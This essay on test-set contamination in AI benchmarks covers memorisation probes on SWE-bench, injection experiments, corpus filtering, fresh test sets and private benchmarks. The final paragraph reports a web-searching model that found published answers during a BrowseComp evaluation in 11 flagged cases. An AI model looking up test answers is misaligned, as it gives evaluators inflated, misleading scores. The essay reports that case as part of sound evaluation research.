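On PathVQA, the low p-value for LLaVA-OneVision probably doesn't come from training on the test set, because BLIP-2 also has a low p-value. The file seems to group questions about the same source slide, so its order isn't arbitrary. Neither control showed the result found for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE, which remained significant at the 5% level after a correction for 27 comparisons (27 × 0.0005 = 0.0135).

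The SLAKE result is the best candidate for a leak in the audit's three main benchmarks, but it doesn't prove one. InstructBLIP didn't reproduce the low value on PathVQA either, so a pattern in a file can affect one clean model and not another, and two clean controls can't rule out a similar cause on SLAKE. The audit's test is also less direct than the original by Oren and colleagues, which makes the model read the items in each new order. Xu and colleagues score every item once and shuffle the saved scores. This can show that easy and hard items form a pattern in the published file, but not that the model gives an item a higher probability after the one that precedes it there.

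The same caution applies to OmniMedVQA, another set of medical questions. Five models had p-values of 0.0028 or lower, and BLIP-2 had 1.000, which Xu and colleagues took as a clean result. But a clean model's p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a value that rounds to 1.000 is as unusual as one below 0.0005. This suggests the order of the file also affected BLIP-2, but in the opposite direction. The public copy that Xu and colleagues used also contains only a training portion, so a developer could have trained on it legitimately.

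### When a model can recite the answer

Code offers more direct evidence, because a model can sometimes write out a solution it has memorised. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks from public software projects, each with a human programmer's fix. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on these tasks.

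OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task, trying different ways to draw out details. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the solutions and could have revealed them, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints, and people reviewed the published examples. OpenAI's article doesn't report how many tasks each model could recite or how many points this added to its score.

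In one example, a task required a parameter that its description never mentioned. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to the parameter and to the software version that introduced it. The project's public release notes contain this information, so the model could have learned it there without training on the benchmark file. This resembles the leak from a web page that a benchmark's builders also used.

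OpenAI instead recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where its probes had found fewer and milder leaks. It later withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because it estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty.

For a captioning benchmark, a tester could use a similar probe, giving a vision-language model an image's file number and asking for the reference caption word for word. This might expose a model that had trained on the benchmark file, but it would miss one that had trained only on the poster shop's copy of the fishing boat photograph, which doesn't include the reference caption.

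## What happens to scores when overlap is added, removed or avoided

Proof that test data leaked into the training set doesn't show how many points the leak added to a score. For someone choosing between two models, the leak matters if it changes which one scores higher.

### When a leak changes the order

Suppose model A would get 60% of a test right and model B 62% without any leaks. Suppose also that training on a test item raises accuracy on it by 14 points, the whole advantage that Ramos and colleagues found on leaked ImageNet photographs.

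| Share leaked to A | Share leaked to B | A's score | B's score | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | B |
| 5% | 0% | 60.7% | 62.0% | B |
| 20% | 0% | 62.8% | 62.0% | A |
| 20% | 20% | 62.8% | 64.8% | B |

A 5% leak adds 0.7 points to A's score and leaves the order alone. A 20% leak adds 2.8 points and reverses it, unless B has the same leak. If p is each model's leaked share and d its gain on leaked items, A overtakes B when

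p(A) × d(A) − p(B) × d(B) > B's true lead.

If leaked test images raise a model's accuracy on those images by 14 points, and model A leads model B by 2 points overall, leakage can have reversed their ranking only if A's share of leaked images exceeds B's by more than 14.3 percentage points. None of the tests that Ramos and colleagues checked against LAION-400M had leaked that much. Country211's overlap with CLIP's training data was large enough, but the gain on those images was far below 14 points.

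The best models are often less than 2 points apart. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, Vals AI's *MMMU Pro* (2026) lists the top three on September 1 as Claude Fable 5.1 (90.64%), Claude Opus 5 (89.88%) and Claude Fable 5 (89.31%). A small leak could reverse gaps like these. But a model that would get 90% right anyway can gain at most 10 points on leaked items of average difficulty, so leaking 5% of the items adds at most half a point to its score. All three models come from Anthropic and probably share much of their training data, so a leak is more likely to raise their scores together.

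Even with identical training data, though, two models may not gain equally from a leak.

### Adding copies on purpose

Researchers can avoid the problem of uneven difficulty by choosing which test items go into the training data. The most detailed such experiments use text.

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained language models of several sizes from scratch. They inserted questions and answers from seven benchmarks at random points in the training data and left out 10,000 other questions. The models in this table were trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio called Chinchilla.

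| Model size, in parameters | Never inserted | Inserted 4 times | Inserted 12 times | Inserted 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.22% | 48.14% | 56.92% | 96.45% |
| 350 million | 44.72% | 55.69% | 69.90% | 95.50% |
| 774 million | 49.16% | 64.76% | 81.30% | 96.05% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.06% | 67.61% | 82.32% | 95.40% |

Including four copies of test items in the training data raised scores on those items by about 6 points for the smallest model and nearly 16 for the largest. If a tenth of a test leaked in this way, the smallest model's overall score would rise by about 0.6 points and the largest model's by about 1.6. Their ranking would stay the same, but the larger model's lead would be overstated by about a point.

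More training on other data shrinks the effect. For the smallest model, 12 copies added 18 points when it trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, but nothing detectable at 15 times that amount. Bordt and colleagues also inserted questions four times into the training data of OLMo-7B, a half-trained model with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain disappeared after 13% of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

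In their small model, even questions inserted 144 times eventually gave no advantage. In a similar experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), 144 copies still had a significant effect after a comparable amount of further training. The effect also lasted for the fewest copies but not for intermediate numbers, and the researchers suspect this is due to differences between the groups of questions.

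CLIP may not forget test images this quickly. When Bordt and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its forgetting stalled. They also found that questions spread evenly through training had more effect than questions concentrated near the end. CLIP-style models typically train on the same pairs many times (32 in Gomez's experiments), so even a single scraped copy recurs throughout training. However, Gomez also found that each pair has less influence as the corpus grows.

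In translation tests, researchers can leak a question without its answer. Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, inserted test sentences 1, 10 or 100 times into the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They scored the translations from 0 to 100 with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation.

Inserting each test sentence with its translation raised scores by up to about 9 BLEU points for the smaller model and 30 for the larger. Scores on the following year's test, which was not inserted, rose much less, so most of the gain was inflation rather than better translation. Inserting only the original sentences, or only the translations, did not consistently raise scores.

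A sentence without its translation is the closest equivalent here to an image-only leak, so this result suggests that such leaks add little to scores. The evidence is indirect because CLIP never trains on an image without text.

A leaked test example can raise scores even when its two halves appear separately in the training data. When Kocyigit and colleagues inserted test sentences and their translations as separate training examples, scores rose more than with the translations alone, though less than with complete pairs. If vision-language models behave similarly, a photograph on one page and its benchmark caption on another could together inflate a score.

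The gains faded here too. In one case, the larger model's German-to-English translation score jumped to about 70 BLEU after 100 copies, then fell to about 40 over roughly 100,000 more training steps. Copies spread evenly through training gave the highest final scores. The researchers had the resources for only one starting point and one order of the data for each model, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

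Injection experiments on image-text models are smaller and less realistic. *Clean Evaluations on Contaminated Visual Language Models* (2024) reports that exposing InternVL to test data raised its BLEU score from 10.5 to 15.0. Park and colleagues found that a single pass of LoRA training on MMStar raised LLaVA-1.5's score from 37.78% to 52.53%. Both models trained on the test answers, so these gains are probably far larger than training on a test photograph with unrelated alt text would produce.

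### Removing copies from the corpus or the test

Radford and colleagues didn't filter CLIP's training data, because a filter protects only the tests that developers already know about. Teams that do filter can reply that they usually know which tests matter most. Gadre and colleagues knew theirs because the tests were part of the competition. They also had another reason to filter, since participants chose their own training data and could have gained by selecting copies of the test images. For commercial developers, a filter can be worthwhile without covering every future test, because they know many of the benchmarks they will report and filtering costs much less than repeating a training run.

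A filter can still miss leaked material from a test the developer knows well. Anthropic removes training samples whose images have the same perceptual hash as a test image. But in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that most question-and-answer pairs from CharXiv, a test about charts from scientific papers, were in the training data as text.

To test whether contamination had raised Mythos Preview's score, Anthropic's staff changed the question or the chart in 100 items so that the right answer was different. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the changed items than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's score. That may be right, but the changed items could also have been slightly easier, as Park and colleagues' altered pictures were. With 100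 items and accuracy near 86%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points.

Anthropic left the MMMU-Pro score out of the system card because it found a large fraction of the benchmark's images in its training data, and few of the questions could be altered without changing their difficulty. The images came mostly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents.

Developers can also leave the corpus unchanged and drop the leaked items from the test. This works for benchmarks that appear after training, as long as someone can still search the corpus. A fair comparison has to drop every item that leaked to any of the models. If 5% of a test leaked to one model and a different 20% to another, both should be scored on the remaining 75%. If each team drops only its own leaks, the models are scored on different sets of items, and one set may be easier.

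Anthropic similarly dropped problems from SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, if any of the Claude models it compared had produced a solution that looked memorised. At its main setting, this removed 8–15% of the problems, depending on the version of the benchmark. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead on SWE-bench Verified had been 13.1 points, so Mythos Preview stayed ahead.

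Filtering the corpus also removes any useful training that the copies provided, which may partly explain why scores dropped when Wiedmann and colleagues retrained their models. Dropping test items doesn't change the model, so any wider benefit from the copies, like the one Spiesberger and colleagues saw in text, still affects the score.

Neither policy does much about images that are only similar to the test images, such as the many sketches in LAION. I think the best policy for most developers is to filter out the tests they already know about and keep the corpus searchable for later ones.

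### Testing on new images

Testing models on new images removes the need to search for copies, provided that the images really are new. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNet-V2, a set of new test photographs collected by following ImageNet's original procedure as closely as possible. Existing classifiers scored 11 to 14 points lower on them, but their ranking was almost exactly the same.

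The drop more likely came from the new photographs being a little harder, despite the care taken to match the old ones, than from researchers tuning their models to the old test. If tuning were the cause, later models should have lost the most, because their developers had had more time to learn what worked on that test, but they lost less than earlier models.

ObjectNet's photographs differ greatly from ImageNet's, showing household objects at unusual angles and against varied backgrounds. The ObjectNet paper reported accuracy 40–45% lower than on other benchmarks. Because the photographs were deliberately difficult, the drop does not measure memorisation.

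If h is the number of points a model loses because the new images are harder, then

drop in score = h + inflation of the old score.

Suppose model A falls by 15 points on a new test and model B by 12. If the harder images lower both scores by the same amount, h, then A's old score was inflated by 3 points more than B's. But the classifiers in the ImageNet-V2 study lost different amounts, so h probably isn't the same for every model. If the new images are easier, h is negative and can completely offset the drop due to inflation.

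In *MMBench-Live*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) automated how new tests are made. They started from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of many visual skills, and had AI agents search the web for recently uploaded pictures that suited each kind of question. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash wrote new questions and answers, and other models checked them. An update of about 5,900 questions takes one to two hours and costs about $30. People checked samples and found 96% of the answers correct.

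A recent upload date doesn't guarantee that a photograph is new, because people often repost old pictures. But the questions were new to the six open models the team tested, which all have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

The rank correlation between the models' average scores on the old and new tests was 0.83, where 1 means the models ranked in the same order on both. Six models would have this correlation if the first swapped places with the second, the third with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth. Comparing the models skill by skill gave a correlation of only 0.43.

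Changes in the order don't necessarily come from contamination. Liu and colleagues built a second version of the new test, using Qwen models instead of GPT to describe the tasks and collect the pictures.

| Model | New test, GPT version | New test, Qwen version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 83.10% | 79.97% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 83.04% | 80.81% |
| Qwen3-VL | 80.41% | 82.45% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 77.18% | 74.30% |
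| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.83% | 72.05% |
| InstructBLIP | 73.85% | 70.73% |

Qwen2.5-VL fell from first to third, and Qwen3-VL rose from third to first. Both versions of the test had new questions, so memorised answers can't explain the switch. The choice of pictures and tasks was evidently enough to change which model ranked first when scores were this close.

The team also looked for memorisation by comparing Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its answers to original and reworded questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, its confidence was 0.0118 higher for the original wording on MMBench and 0.0060 higher on the new test. Liu and colleagues take the smaller difference as a sign of weaker memorisation. Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorised the new questions, because it came out before the models that wrote them. About half of the difference on MMBench could therefore have a cause other than memorisation.

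### Keeping the test private

A new test becomes less useful once its questions and answers spread online, so some benchmark builders keep them private. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether this keeps benchmarks useful for longer. They called a benchmark saturated when the scores of its top five models were too close to tell apart reliably. Of the 60 text benchmarks they studied, 29 were saturated, and private ones were no less likely to be saturated than public ones.

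Only four of the 60 tests were private, so the study is weak evidence that keeping a test private makes no difference. Even if none of the four had been saturated, four tests chosen at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time.

Saturation is different from contamination. Top scores can bunch together even on a private test, because the models have mastered the task. A leak can also widen the gaps between top scores on a public test. Akhtar and colleagues found that 54.5% of tests over five years old were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less often saturated, partly because the saturation measure is defined so that the same gap between models counts as more reliable on a larger test.

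Images in a private test set can still end up in training data if they came from public web pages, as those in the hidden test set of Conceptual Captions did. Using newly taken photographs would prevent this.

Keeping answers private also helps when the model being tested can search the web, because it may find published answers during the test. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered one score in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 after a review flagged 11 such cases. The score, on a test of web research called BrowseComp, fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.
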